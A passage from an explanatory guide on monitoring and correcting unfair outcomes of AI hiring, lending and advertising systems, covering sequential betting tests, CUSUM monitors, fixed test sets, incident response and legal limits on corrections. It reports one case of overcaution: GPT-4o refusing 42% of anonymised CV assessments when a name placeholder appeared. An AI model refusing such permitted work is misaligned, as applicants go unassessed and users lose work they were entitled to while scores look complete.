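If the model is fair, the sceptic's gains and losses balance on average, so average wealth stays at 1. The sceptic stops betting on reaching 20. If more than one fair model in 20 took the sceptic that far, those cases alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off for a fair model, however often the firm checks. For a 1% limit, the firm would set the alarm at 100. Statisticians call such methods "anytime-valid".

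With rates of 50% and 38%, the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth grows on average by 0.31 × ln 1.2 + 0.19 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0141 per pair. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 210 pairs at that rate. Typical wealth would be about 4 after 100 pairs and 17 after 200.

The wait can be much shorter or longer by chance, and roughly one time in ten it would exceed 400 pairs. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the firm needs about 300 pairs. A single test, planned in advance and designed to detect only a gap against women, would need about 210. The firm needs the extra 90 pairs to be able to check the results at any time.

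A stake can be too large. At 0.5, the sceptic's wealth would tend to shrink even though the gap is real, because the losses would outweigh the gains. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, up to a limit of 0.5. The stake can also become negative, so the test can detect a gap in women's favour.

In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting test usually detected unfair models sooner than repeated conventional tests with a similar false-alarm rate.

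#### What the method assumes

The firm must set each stake before it sees the next pair. Outcomes must lie between 0 and 1, so the firm has to rescale salaries or scores first. The cases must also represent the people the firm wants to know about. If staff check applications from one region more often than others, the firm has to give those cases less weight.

The 5% limit also assumes that, if the model is fair, the next man and woman have the same expected outcome regardless of earlier cases. Real data can break such assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that related change detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. It recommends running the monitor on clean data first, counting the alarms and checking whether successive cases depend on one another.

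The recruitment firm could shuffle the sex labels on last year's applications a few hundred times and run the monitor on each version. If the monitor raises an alarm in clearly more than 5% of the versions, the software is faulty. Shuffling removes any real dependence between sex and the order of applications, so the firm has to check for that separately.

#### Unequal groups and changing rates

When one group is larger, Chugg and colleagues wait until each group has a new case, then average the results that have built up in the larger group. If four men apply for every woman, the sceptic bets on the difference between the four men's average result and the woman's. Averaging reduces the noise, so in the example the alarm is raised after about 170 women instead of 210.

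With several groups, the sceptic plays several games at once and needs more wealth in any one of them to raise the alarm. Five ethnic groups, for example, require four games, and the alarm threshold in each is a wealth of 80 instead of 20. The firm can also ignore gaps below a chosen size, but the test then takes longer to detect larger gaps. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a 12-point gap takes roughly three times as long to detect.

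Both groups' rates can change over time without causing false alarms, as long as they stay equal. If a gap opens and lasts, the test will eventually detect it, but it may miss a gap that closes quickly.

A long fair period can delay the alarm. With a fixed stake of 0.2 and equal rates of 50%, typical wealth falls to about 0.05 after 300 pairs. If a 12-point gap then opens, the alarm takes about 430 more pairs. Adjustable stakes reduce this delay. The firm can restart the test with each new model version so that evidence about the old model doesn't carry over to the new one, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. A firm that expects four versions in a year can keep the total risk at 5% by setting the alarm at a wealth of 80 for each.

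A cumulative average on a dashboard is also slow to show a change. If 40% of the first 1,000 women got an interview but only 20% of the next 200, the overall rate would still be 36.7%. Tools such as *FairMon* (2026) plot fairness measures over time, and the firm should make sure the charts it uses show recent results separately.

#### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor is an older method for detecting lasting changes. Each period, it takes the amount by which the gap between groups exceeds its normal level, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. The total never falls below zero, so years of good results don't delay an alarm. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical models, applies this method to differences between patients with different insurance. The paper reports both the delay before a real alarm and the average time between false ones,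 because a monitor can look good if only one is reported.

The choice of limit matters a lot. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* ran such a monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset. The monitor flagged nine almost at once because they were unfair from the start, flagged five after seven or eight steps of a simulated decline, and never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, above the paper's limit of 0.1, but didn't stay above it long enough to be flagged.

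### Testing a supplier's model with few queries

The insurer may want to test the software company's model by sending it applications and looking at the answers. If each query costs money, the insurer will want to stop as soon as the result is clear. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested how many queries this takes. They audited models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000, allowing up to 4,000 queries and tolerating a gap of five points between men and women. After each query, the audit could accept the model, reject it or continue.

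| Gap in favourable predictions | Average queries with yes/no answers only | With scores | With raw model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |

The raw outputs are the numbers a model produces before converting them into probabilities. Access to them made the audit of the second model about three times as fast. But tests of scores and raw outputs measure the gap in decisions only indirectly, so an insurer that uses them should confirm the result on decisions.

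The audits often failed when the gap was close to the limit. In one model, the gap among people who actually earned over $50,000 was 7.5 points, and 80% of audits that used only yes/no answers ended without a verdict. For the model with the 9.2-point gap, audits that stopped early were right in 75% of runs, while those that used all 4,000 queries were right in every run. The stopping limits also had no exact guarantee on error rates. Insurers should not count an inconclusive audit as a pass, and should use the full sample for important decisions when they can.

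### When outcomes arrive late

The firm knows within days who got an interview, but it may take a year to learn who does the job well. Until then it can monitor selection rates but not error rates. Lenders and insurers face similar delays with defaults and fraud.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes seven kinds of signal that a firm can use while it waits:

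| Signal | What it can show early | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the model's scores | Applicants unlike those before | Scores that look normal but have become wrong |
| Applicants' characteristics | A different mix of people | Changes in how similar people perform |
| The model's confidence | Unfamiliar cases | A model that is confidently wrong |
| Disagreement with a second model | Unstable decisions | Mistakes that both models make |
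| Overrides, complaints and manual reviews | Problems that people have noticed | Staffing or policy changes that look like model faults |
| Outcomes that arrive early | The first real errors | Later outcomes that differ from the early ones |
| Approximate outcomes from other data | A rough running estimate | Errors in the approximation |

Solozobov tested the first three on 590,540 online transactions, some fraudulent, over 182 days. The monitor detected input changes in all five test periods, whether or not the link between inputs and fraud also changed. It failed in every period to detect a change in the fraud labels alone, even though the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

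The 0% result was certain in advance, because the three signals depend only on the inputs and the model, and neither changed. It is still a useful warning, because the insurer could change the job so that patience matters more than speed. The same CVs would arrive and get the same scores, but the scores may no longer predict who does well. The firm can detect this only from real outcomes, so it needs to check a sample of them regularly.

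The study covered overall performance, not differences between groups. To monitor fairness, the firm would have to calculate each signal separately for each group.

### Why a gap changes

An alarm shows that the results have probably become unequal, but not why. It also doesn't show when the change began, because the evidence takes time to build up. The four main causes of such a change need different responses.

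#### Different people

If a model recommends 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the others, and half of the men and half of the women are capable, it recommends 50% of each group. If a recruitment campaign then brings in many inexperienced women, so that only 30% of female applicants are capable, the model recommends 38% of women. This creates a 12-point gap between men and women, although the model treats equally capable people exactly as before.

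*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if only the share of qualified people in each group changes, a fixed model's error rates stay the same but its selection rates can diverge between groups. Comparing error rates and selection rates therefore helps to identify the cause of a gap. It doesn't show whether the gap is lawful, since the firm's own advertising may have caused the change.

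The system's decisions can also change who applies and how they score. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that lends equally to two groups with different average credit scores. If more borrowers in the lower-scoring group default, that group's scores fall further and the gap widens. A monitor that checks only approval rates would not detect this change.

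#### A changed model

Updating a model can close one gap between groups and open another. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict complications after surgery, then followed them through 2023. The study covered 1.74 million operations. They left one version unchanged and updated another whenever its predictions for patients as a whole became less reliable.

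For hospital readmissions, the updates returned the accuracy gap between men and women to near its original size. For pneumonia, they had no effect on this gap. They also improved calibration more for men than for women, so the calibration gap, which had narrowed, widened again. About 91% of the operations were on men, so an update that suits the average patient mostly suits men. A firm should therefore compare groups before it accepts any update, even one that improves overall accuracy.

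#### Changed staff behaviour

The model's recommendations may stay equal across groups while recruiters start to overrule them more often for one group. A new manager or a busy month can cause this. If the gap between groups grows in the firm's interview figures but not in its recommendation figures, staff decisions are the likely cause.

#### A changed market

A model's prices can become more or less fair even if they stay the same. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois. The county had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax. It introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

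Liu compared assessments with sale prices before and after each change, using as a control the areas that did not yet have the model. In the main analysis, which covered 176,567 sales in Chicago, the model roughly halved the relative overvaluation of cheap homes. In the southern suburbs it had no measurable effect, although assessments there had been just as unequal in 2017.

Much of this was due to the housing market. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Assessments stay fixed for three years, so cheap homes became less overvalued without any new assessment. Liu's measure of inequality fell by nearly a fifth while the 2017 values were still in force. Prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, just as the new model arrived, which left its values there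 too high.

Liu concludes that audits should be timed by changes in the market rather than by fixed dates. The evidence comes from one county, and Liu's explanation for why the new model was no more accurate in the south is less certain than the measured price changes. But the argument applies wherever a firm fixes prices or pay for a period. If market wages rise faster in jobs that women mostly do, a pay model that the insurer updates once a year will underpay women a little more each month. The firm should recheck when relative prices or wages change, as well as on fixed dates.

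Some market changes affect everyone and shouldn't trigger a fairness alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for loan models that responds only to changes in which borrowers default, not to changes in the overall number of defaults.

### A fixed test set

The firm can tell whether a change in results comes from the model rather than another cause by keeping a fixed set of applications and running it through the system after every update. Because the applications stay the same, a lasting change in their results must come from the model or its settings. Before launch, the firm should run the set several times to learn how much the results vary by chance.

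Suppose the set contains 500 men's and 500 women's CVs, and the old model recommends 200 of each. The new model still recommends 200 men but only 170 women. Among the women, 40 have lost a recommendation and 10 have gained one. McNemar's test gives (40 − 10)² ÷ 50 = 18, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The firm should reject the update or find out what changed.

| Cause | Fixed test set | Live results |
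|---|---|---|
| Different people | Same results as before | The gap in recommendations changes, along with the mix of applicants |
| Changed model | Results change | The gap in recommendations usually changes from the date of the update |
| Changed staff behaviour | Same results as before | Only the gap in interviews changes |
| Changed market | Same results as before | Recommendations or prices may stay the same, but their gap from current outcomes or market values changes |

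Several causes can act at once, so the table is a starting point for an investigation. After a year or two, the test set may no longer resemble current applicants. If so, the firm should add new cases and keep the old ones for comparison. The firm should keep the test set secret from the developer.

If an AI model grades the system's answers, the grader can change too. Li's solution is to keep a second fixed set of answers that people have already graded and have the AI regrade them throughout. If its grades move away from the human ones, the grader has changed. With 200 such answers and one regraded for every five new cases, this method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 answers and one regraded for every 20 cases, it detected the change in only 7% of runs, so a small set can give false reassurance.

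A contract may require the supplier to give notice of model changes, but the firm should also rerun the fixed set on a regular schedule to catch unannounced changes.

### A sample schedule

How often a firm should check depends on how many cases it handles and how much harm an undetected problem could do. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), batches of 1,000 people from a census dataset gave confidence intervals 7 to 11 points wide for the gap between groups. A firm with 100 applicants a month would learn very little from a single month's data. Setting a minimum group size of 500 left out the two smallest ethnic groups, which reduced the measured gap from 33 to 29 points. A firm that sets a minimum should report which groups it left out and test them in other ways.

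The figures below are illustrative. "Wealth" refers to the betting test.

| Service | Volume and risk | Live comparison | Alarm level | Fixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for the insurer's call centre | 1,000 applicants a month; jobs at stake | Update daily, review weekly | Wealth of 20 | Before every update, and monthly |
| Screening for a small employer | 40 applicants a month; jobs at stake | Update after each vacancy and keep adding up | Wealth of 10 | Before every update, and quarterly |
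| Routine chatbot answers in several languages | 100,000 replies a month; mostly minor harm | Grade a random sample weekly | Wealth of 100, with a tolerated gap of 2 points | Before every update, and weekly |
| Suggested starting pay | 200 suggestions a month; lasting loss of income | Compare monthly with current market pay | Wealth of 20, or market pay in one type of job moving 5% relative to others | Before every update, and monthly |
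| Dangerous advice or a missed crisis | Any volume; risk to life | Review every report at once | One confirmed case | Before every update |

The small employer accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm because its data build up slowly. If half its applicants are women, it gets 20 pairs a month, and even with an alarm threshold of 10 it would typically take eight months to detect a 12-point gap. It therefore has to rely mainly on its fixed test set. The chatbot produces so much data that a stricter threshold adds little delay.

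Each monitor adds to the total number of false alarms. A recruitment firm that runs 40 monitors, each with an alarm at 20, should expect up to two false alarms over the monitors' lifetimes. The firm should decide in advance who will investigate an alarm and how quickly. If it is the developer of a high-risk system, it should include this in the monitoring plan that the EU AI Act will require.

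## Stopping the harm, correcting the system and compensating people

One month after the software company updates the screening model, the recruitment firm's monitor raises an alarm. During that month 800 men and 200 women applied to the insurer's call centre, and 50% of the men and 38% of the women reached interview. The recruitment firm found the gap, but only the software company can retrain the model and only the insurer can offer anyone a job. The three firms should have agreed beforehand who does what, for example like this:

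| Step | Developer (software company) | Service provider (recruitment firm) | Client (insurer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Explains what the update changed | Rechecks the figures and runs the fixed test set | Supplies interview and offer records |
| Judge severity | Checks whether other customers have the same problem | Proposes a level of severity | Can raise the level |
| Restrict or stop | Keeps the old version available | Holds rejections and switches versions | Can order a stop |
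| Preserve records | Keeps both model versions and the training data | Keeps applications, scores, settings and messages | Keeps interview notes and offers |
| Notify | Tells other customers and, where the law requires it, the regulator | Tells the insurer and the software company | Tells its own managers and any regulator it must inform |
| Find the cause | Tests the model's features | Tests its own settings and recruiters' choices | Checks its cut-offs and managers' choices |
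| Correct | Retrains or replaces the model | Changes settings, instructions and working methods | Decides what the job requires |
| Verify | Tests the new model | Repeats the tests on fresh cases | Accepts or refuses the result |
| Repair past decisions | Rescores old applications | Finds and contacts candidates | Interviews, hires and pays |
| Close | Confirms which version is live | Updates its tests | Signs off |

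### The first days

The recruitment firm first checks its records for mistakes, because the gap may not exist if the log counts some applications twice. It then reruns its fixed test set. As in the earlier example, the new model recommends 200 of the 500 men and 170 of the 500 women, a gap of six points that the old model didn't have. The update therefore caused part of the 12-point gap in live interviews. The rest may come from the applicants, the recruiters or chance, so correcting the model may not remove it.

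How quickly the firm must act depends on how much each person loses, how many people are affected and whether the loss is reversible. Acting the same day is justified here because, if the 12-point gap is real, about 24 women a month miss out on an interview, and the insurer will soon fill the jobs.

The firm can hold the rejection emails, keep some interview places open and go back to the old version of the model instead of switching everything off. The insurer should be able to insist on more. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes "kill-switch" rights that let a customer suspend an AI agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees.

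#### When to fall back on manual work

If the old version has the same fault, or the software company has already withdrawn it, people may have to take over the AI's work. Recruiters could reread the month's 524 rejected applications in about 35 hours, at four minutes each. Manual work is usually safer when a mistake could do lasting harm and nobody yet knows the cause of the fault, if the firm has enough trained staff.

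But manual decisions can be biased too. In the 2004 experiment, human employers gave 50% more callbacks to CVs with white-sounding names. The recruiters should use written criteria, read the CVs without names and keep comparing the results for each group. Two recruiters with 2,400 applicants for a position will probably skim the CVs, so an older model with good test results may be fairer. The chatbot is easier to replace, with a link to the job advert and the phone number of someone who can answer questions.

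#### Records, notices and the cause

Holding back emails doesn't destroy evidence, but switching model versions can overwrite settings and logs. Before a switch, an engineer should copy the model version, cut-offs, prompts and scores, and stop any routine deletion. If the firm holds ethnicity data under Article 4a of the EU AI Act, it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It should check the fix before treating the bias as corrected.

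The recruitment firm then tells the insurer and the software company within the contract's notice period. The first notice can be short, as long as it separates what the firm knows from what it suspects. The software company should warn its other customers, who probably received the same update. If EU reporting rules apply, the company must also tell the authorities before changing the model in any way that could hide the cause.

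The software company changes one detail at a time to find the cause. Suppose it edits every test CV so that all past jobs appear as full-time, and the new model then recommends 201 men and 198 women. The penalty for part-time work would then explain nearly all of the six-point gap.

The company also has to find out why the penalty grew. Suppose it trained the update to predict how many calls an employee would resolve in the first year. Former part-timers more often chose part-time shifts again, so they resolved fewer calls in total, even if they resolved as many per hour. The model therefore learned to give lower scores to anyone who had worked part-time.

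### Choosing a correction

| Correction | In the recruitment case | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Add records of more employees with part-time histories | The new records may contain the same bias |
| Better label | Predict calls resolved per hour instead of per year | The new label may be unfair to staff who get the hardest calls |
| Removed or replaced input | Replace "part-time" with years of relevant experience | Gaps in job dates may act as a proxy; accuracy may fall |
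| Reweighting | Give successful women's records more weight in training | A few unusual records can have too much influence |
| Search for a less discriminatory alternative | Train many versions and compare accuracy and impact ratio | The best result may be luck |
| Changed threshold | Lower the cut-off for everyone | The insurer has to interview more people |
| Changed prompt or source document | Tell the CV summariser to ignore working hours; correct the closing date in the chatbot's source | Other answers may change too |
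| Output filter | Block summaries that mention family duties | The filter blocks harmless text and can't detect an average gap |
| Retraining | Build a new version on corrected records | Gaps for other groups may open |
| Withdrawal | Stop using the model | Work slows down, and human bias may replace the model's |

Reweighting shows how a correction can depend on a hidden assumption. Suppose the training data contain 600 men, of whom the insurer hired 300, and 400 women, of whom it hired 100. One common formula is:

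weight = (share of people in the group × share with the outcome) ÷ share with both

Of all the people, 40% are women, 40% were hired, and 10% are women who were hired. Each hired woman therefore gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 1.6, and each hired man a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or 0.8. After weighting, both groups have a hiring rate of 40%. Weighting is sensible if the whole difference in the old hiring rates was unfair. If some of it reflected a real job requirement, the new model will make less accurate predictions, and it may still penalise part-time work.

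Lowering the cut-off requires no assumption about the past, but it can be expensive. In the earlier example of a two-point gap in average scores, lowering the cut-off from 72 to 62 raises the impact ratio from 0.73 to 0.84 but more than triples the number of interviews.

#### Changing what the model predicts

The best-known case of a faulty label comes from American health care. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

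The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm could therefore predict costs well and still underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

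The researchers then retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. According to Walter, this cut the bias by 84%, and they began an unpaid collaboration to improve the algorithm further. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the day after the study came out, New York's regulators wrote to the algorithm's maker, Optum, telling it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings. PBS reported at the time that nobody knew how the algorithm had affected the care patients received.

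The figures come from one algorithm at one medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers stated this limit themselves. The mechanism is much more general. The recruitment firm's model has the same fault, using yearly calls where the medical algorithm used yearly costs.

Finding a better label may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on a health dataset with the same problem. The method could identify the least biased of three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The insurer could run a similar comparison on a few hundred employees before anyone retrains the model.

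The choice of inputs also matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies this using the same health algorithm. When the label is faulty, adding an input can make predictions of the label more accurate but decisions worse. For example, if the insurer keeps yearly calls as its label, data on candidates' childcare arrangements might improve the prediction but increase the penalty.

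### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A developer can also train many models on different combinations of inputs and settings, measure each one's accuracy and impact ratio, and choose one that does well on both. It is hard for the firm to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups. The lender Upstart and its independent monitor spent much of a three-year review on this question and never agreed.

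Upstart's AI model uses unconventional data, including applicants' education, to determine who gets a loan and at what price. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, feared that the education data would disadvantage Black borrowers. In December 2020, they and Upstart agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor the model.

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), states that no input appeared to act as a close proxy for race or sex, but Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates. The monitor also identified another model that would probably have met Upstart's needs with a smaller gap. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended a method for future versions instead of that alternative.

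Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations. It agreed to look for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule, but planned to use its newest search technique only below 0.80 because of the cost. It did not accept the monitor's test of whether an alternative was accurate enough.

Suppose Upstart's current model has an accuracy score of 80.0, and its score on new loans is likely to fall between 79 and 81. An alternative scores 79.5 and approves more Black applicants. Under the monitor's test, the alternative is acceptable because 79.5 lies within the current model's likely range. Upstart would instead compare the two models directly. If it found that the alternative was worse by 0.5, give or take 0.2, it would reject it. (These numbers are invented.)

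Upstart argued that lenders and investors supply its capital and are very sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions. The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter in practice. In its experience, alternative models often score slightly worse because developers have already tuned the current model to the chosen measure. If an alternative has to match that score exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one. Still, the monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

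Upstart's comparison is the better way to learn whether one model is less accurate than another, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the loss of accuracy matters, because with enough loans almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The monitor's range has a related weakness. To the extent that it depends on the amount of data, it narrows as data are added, so an alternative that passed could later fail.

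A firm can avoid both problems by deciding how large a loss of performance it will accept before it starts the search. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders already do this, using the fall in performance they tolerate before rebuilding a model. If the insurer wouldn't rebuild its screening model over a 2% loss of accuracy, it will struggle to argue that a 1% loss is too much to accept in order to interview women fairly.

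Whatever limit it chooses, the firm should test the model it selects on new data. If it trains 200 versions and picks the one with the best impact ratio, part of that ratio will be due to luck.

### Adjusting who gets the result

To correct how it delivered housing adverts, Meta kept its main prediction system and changed that system's results. In *United States v. Meta Platforms*, summarised on the Justice Department's website, the government alleged in June 2022 that Meta's algorithms decided which Facebook users saw housing adverts partly on the basis of race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta settled within a week. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054 (then the legal maximum), stopped using one audience-finding tool for housing adverts and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

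The system compares the people who see an advert with those who could have seen it, counting how many times the advert appears to each group. If men and women could each have received 50% of the views, but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is half the sum of the two differences, or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to reduce the variance. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode.

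The settlement set targets for the share of housing adverts with a low variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) checked them for May to August 2024. For adverts with over 1,000 views, the results were:

| Measure | Required share of adverts | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
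| Variance by estimated race of at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, which Meta pays and the Justice Department approved, worked mainly from totals that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying adverts. In 36 paired experiments, they ran each advert once with the system on and once with it off. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

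The fix worked, but with the system on, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In six pairs, the researchers advertised a hair product that Meta's algorithm would tend to show to Black women. In four of these, the system reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared. This is called levelling down, because it narrows the gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The researchers also tried splitting the advertising budget, which reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's system, so the losses were avoidable.

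The settlement's measure also had gaps. Showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. Every advert above the minimum size counted the same, so Meta could have met the 81% target while leaving out its largest adverts. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. Imana and colleagues say the terms allowed this, but don't claim that Meta did it.

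Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system beyond housing. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, its racial variance stayed above 10%, close to the result with no correction. Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets for those categories. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. A month before that date, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* page still required US advertisers to label adverts for financial products.

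### Prompts and filters for language models

A service provider that uses somebody else's language model usually can't retrain it, so it first tries new instructions or filters. Instructions alone have worked poorly in recent tests.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 Japanese-format CVs under 12 pairs of male and female names. Female names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. When the researchers told the models to ignore the name and gender completely, the difference was 0.14, which wasn't a statistically significant change. Llama 3.3 had shown no significant bias before the instruction, but showed a small, significant preference for women after it.

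Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference between the male and female versions, which was almost inevitable because the versions were then identical. Scores in general did not change. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests once a placeholder replaced the name, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety training. A recruitment firm that looked only at the completed scores would think the filter had worked, even though about two in five applicants had not been assessed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may not react this way, but any firm that adds a filter should count refusals before and after adding it.

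Other studies have found similar problems with instructions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two anti-bias prompts for hiring, and neither reliably reduced bias. The prompts worked best on suggested pay, where the models had favoured men, but they also made the models less likely to hire. Such a fix could narrow a gap between men and women but leave both with fewer interviews.

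Removing names from CVs isn't enough to prevent bias when other clues to a candidate's background remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that subtle cultural markers in anonymised CVs led to bias in 18 models. Asking the models to explain their decisions tended to increase the bias on average, although it reduced the bias in some models.

By contrast, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that asking models to explain their reasoning helped. It measured how much lower models scored interview answers with cautious wording ("I think") than confident ones. An anti-bias prompt reduced the gap by about 10.5%, and a prompt that also asked for reasoning reduced it by 22.5%. Fine-tuning, which means further training the model, reduced it by 65.8%, but a service provider can use fine-tuning only if it can train the model or persuade the developer to.

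A firm can try a prompt as a quick measure, but it shouldn't close an incident based on that alone. If the firm knows which clue causes the bias, an input filter is more reliable than a prompt. An output filter can help block insults and private addresses, but it can't correct a 2% pay gap.

### How far a correction may use race or sex

The software company corrects the system by having it predict calls per hour, which removes the penalty for part-time work. This change is easy to defend in court because it applies to everyone and helps a man with a part-time history as much as a woman with one.

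Corrections that treat individuals differently by group are much riskier. Relman Colfax explains that US credit and housing law, with few exceptions, forbids lenders to use a protected characteristic or a close proxy as a model input. Using one can be unlawful even if the model doesn't disadvantage any group. Title VII bans both adjusting test scores and setting different cut-offs by race or sex. In Britain, an employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only in narrow circumstances, such as when choosing between two equally qualified people.

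Lawyers disagree about whether corrections may legally use race or sex to build or choose a model but not to score anyone. The main example is a search for a less discriminatory alternative. Its defenders point out that the chosen model treats two people with the same record identically, and that liability under disparate-impact law can depend on whether such an alternative exists. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to all races.

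Critics reply that a firm still makes a decision based on race when it picks a model because of its racial results. The chosen model will turn down some applicants whom the rejected model would have approved. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines is based on a similar concern.

The defenders' case is stronger when the firm removes something the job doesn't need, since nobody has a fair claim to benefit from a faulty measure. It is weaker when the firm chooses between two equally sound models only to reach a target ratio. The risk increases further when the correction depends on a group's make-up. Upstart, for example, adjusted the graduate incomes it used for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group, so that those colleges matched the others on average.

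In 2022 the Justice Department required Meta to use estimates of people's race to adjust who saw its adverts. Official views can change quickly, and a firm that copied this method for hiring today could not count on the department's approval.

The recruitment firm should therefore write down its reasons before it acts. It can show rejected men and women alike a reason such as "part-time history doesn't predict calls per hour", but giving "we needed more women" as the reason would invite a discrimination claim.

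### Checking that the correction worked

The recruitment firm reruns the fixed test set, and the corrected model recommends 199 men and 197 women. That is encouraging, but the software company corrected the model with the test's earlier results in mind, so the firm should repeat the test on CVs that the company has never seen. It can also use what Morgan Lewis calls shadow-mode operation, in which the new model scores real applications while another process makes the decisions.

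Live results take longer. Half of the original 12-point gap may have had nothing to do with the model, so the firm wants to know whether a six-point gap remains. The number of cases that it needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the typical interview rate and d is the gap to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.06, n is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0036, or about 1,090 cases per group. A 12-point gap needs about 270 cases per group, and a three-point gap about 4,360.

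With 200 women applying a month, the firm would need more than five months to reach 1,090. Because four men apply for each woman, a sample of about 680 women and 2,720 men would be enough, but collecting it would still take over three months. After one month, the firm could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 points or more, so detecting no gap by then would be very weak evidence against a gap of six points.

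Even the full sample doesn't prove equality. With 1,090 people in each group and identical interview rates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about four percentage points in the men's favour to about four in the women's. Before seeing the results, the insurer should decide whether it can accept that much uncertainty.

The firm also has to check for side effects at the same time. The Upstart monitor would not recommend an alternative that created a significant gap for another protected group, clearly worsened an existing gap or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. As Meta's case suggests, the recruitment firm should also compare the number of interviews with the number before the incident. If men's interview rate falls from 50% to the women's rate of 38%, the impact ratio rises to 1.00 without making any woman better off.

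Ferrara also proposes testing whether a second model can predict each applicant's sex from how much each feature raised or lowered their score. If its predictions are better than chance, the screening model may still be treating men and women differently. Lawful differences, such as qualifications, can produce the same result, so the test can help the firm decide where to investigate but can't establish whether the screening model discriminates.

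If the model passes every test and women's interview rate is still six points lower, the firm should look at its recruiters.

### Repairing past decisions

#### Finding the people

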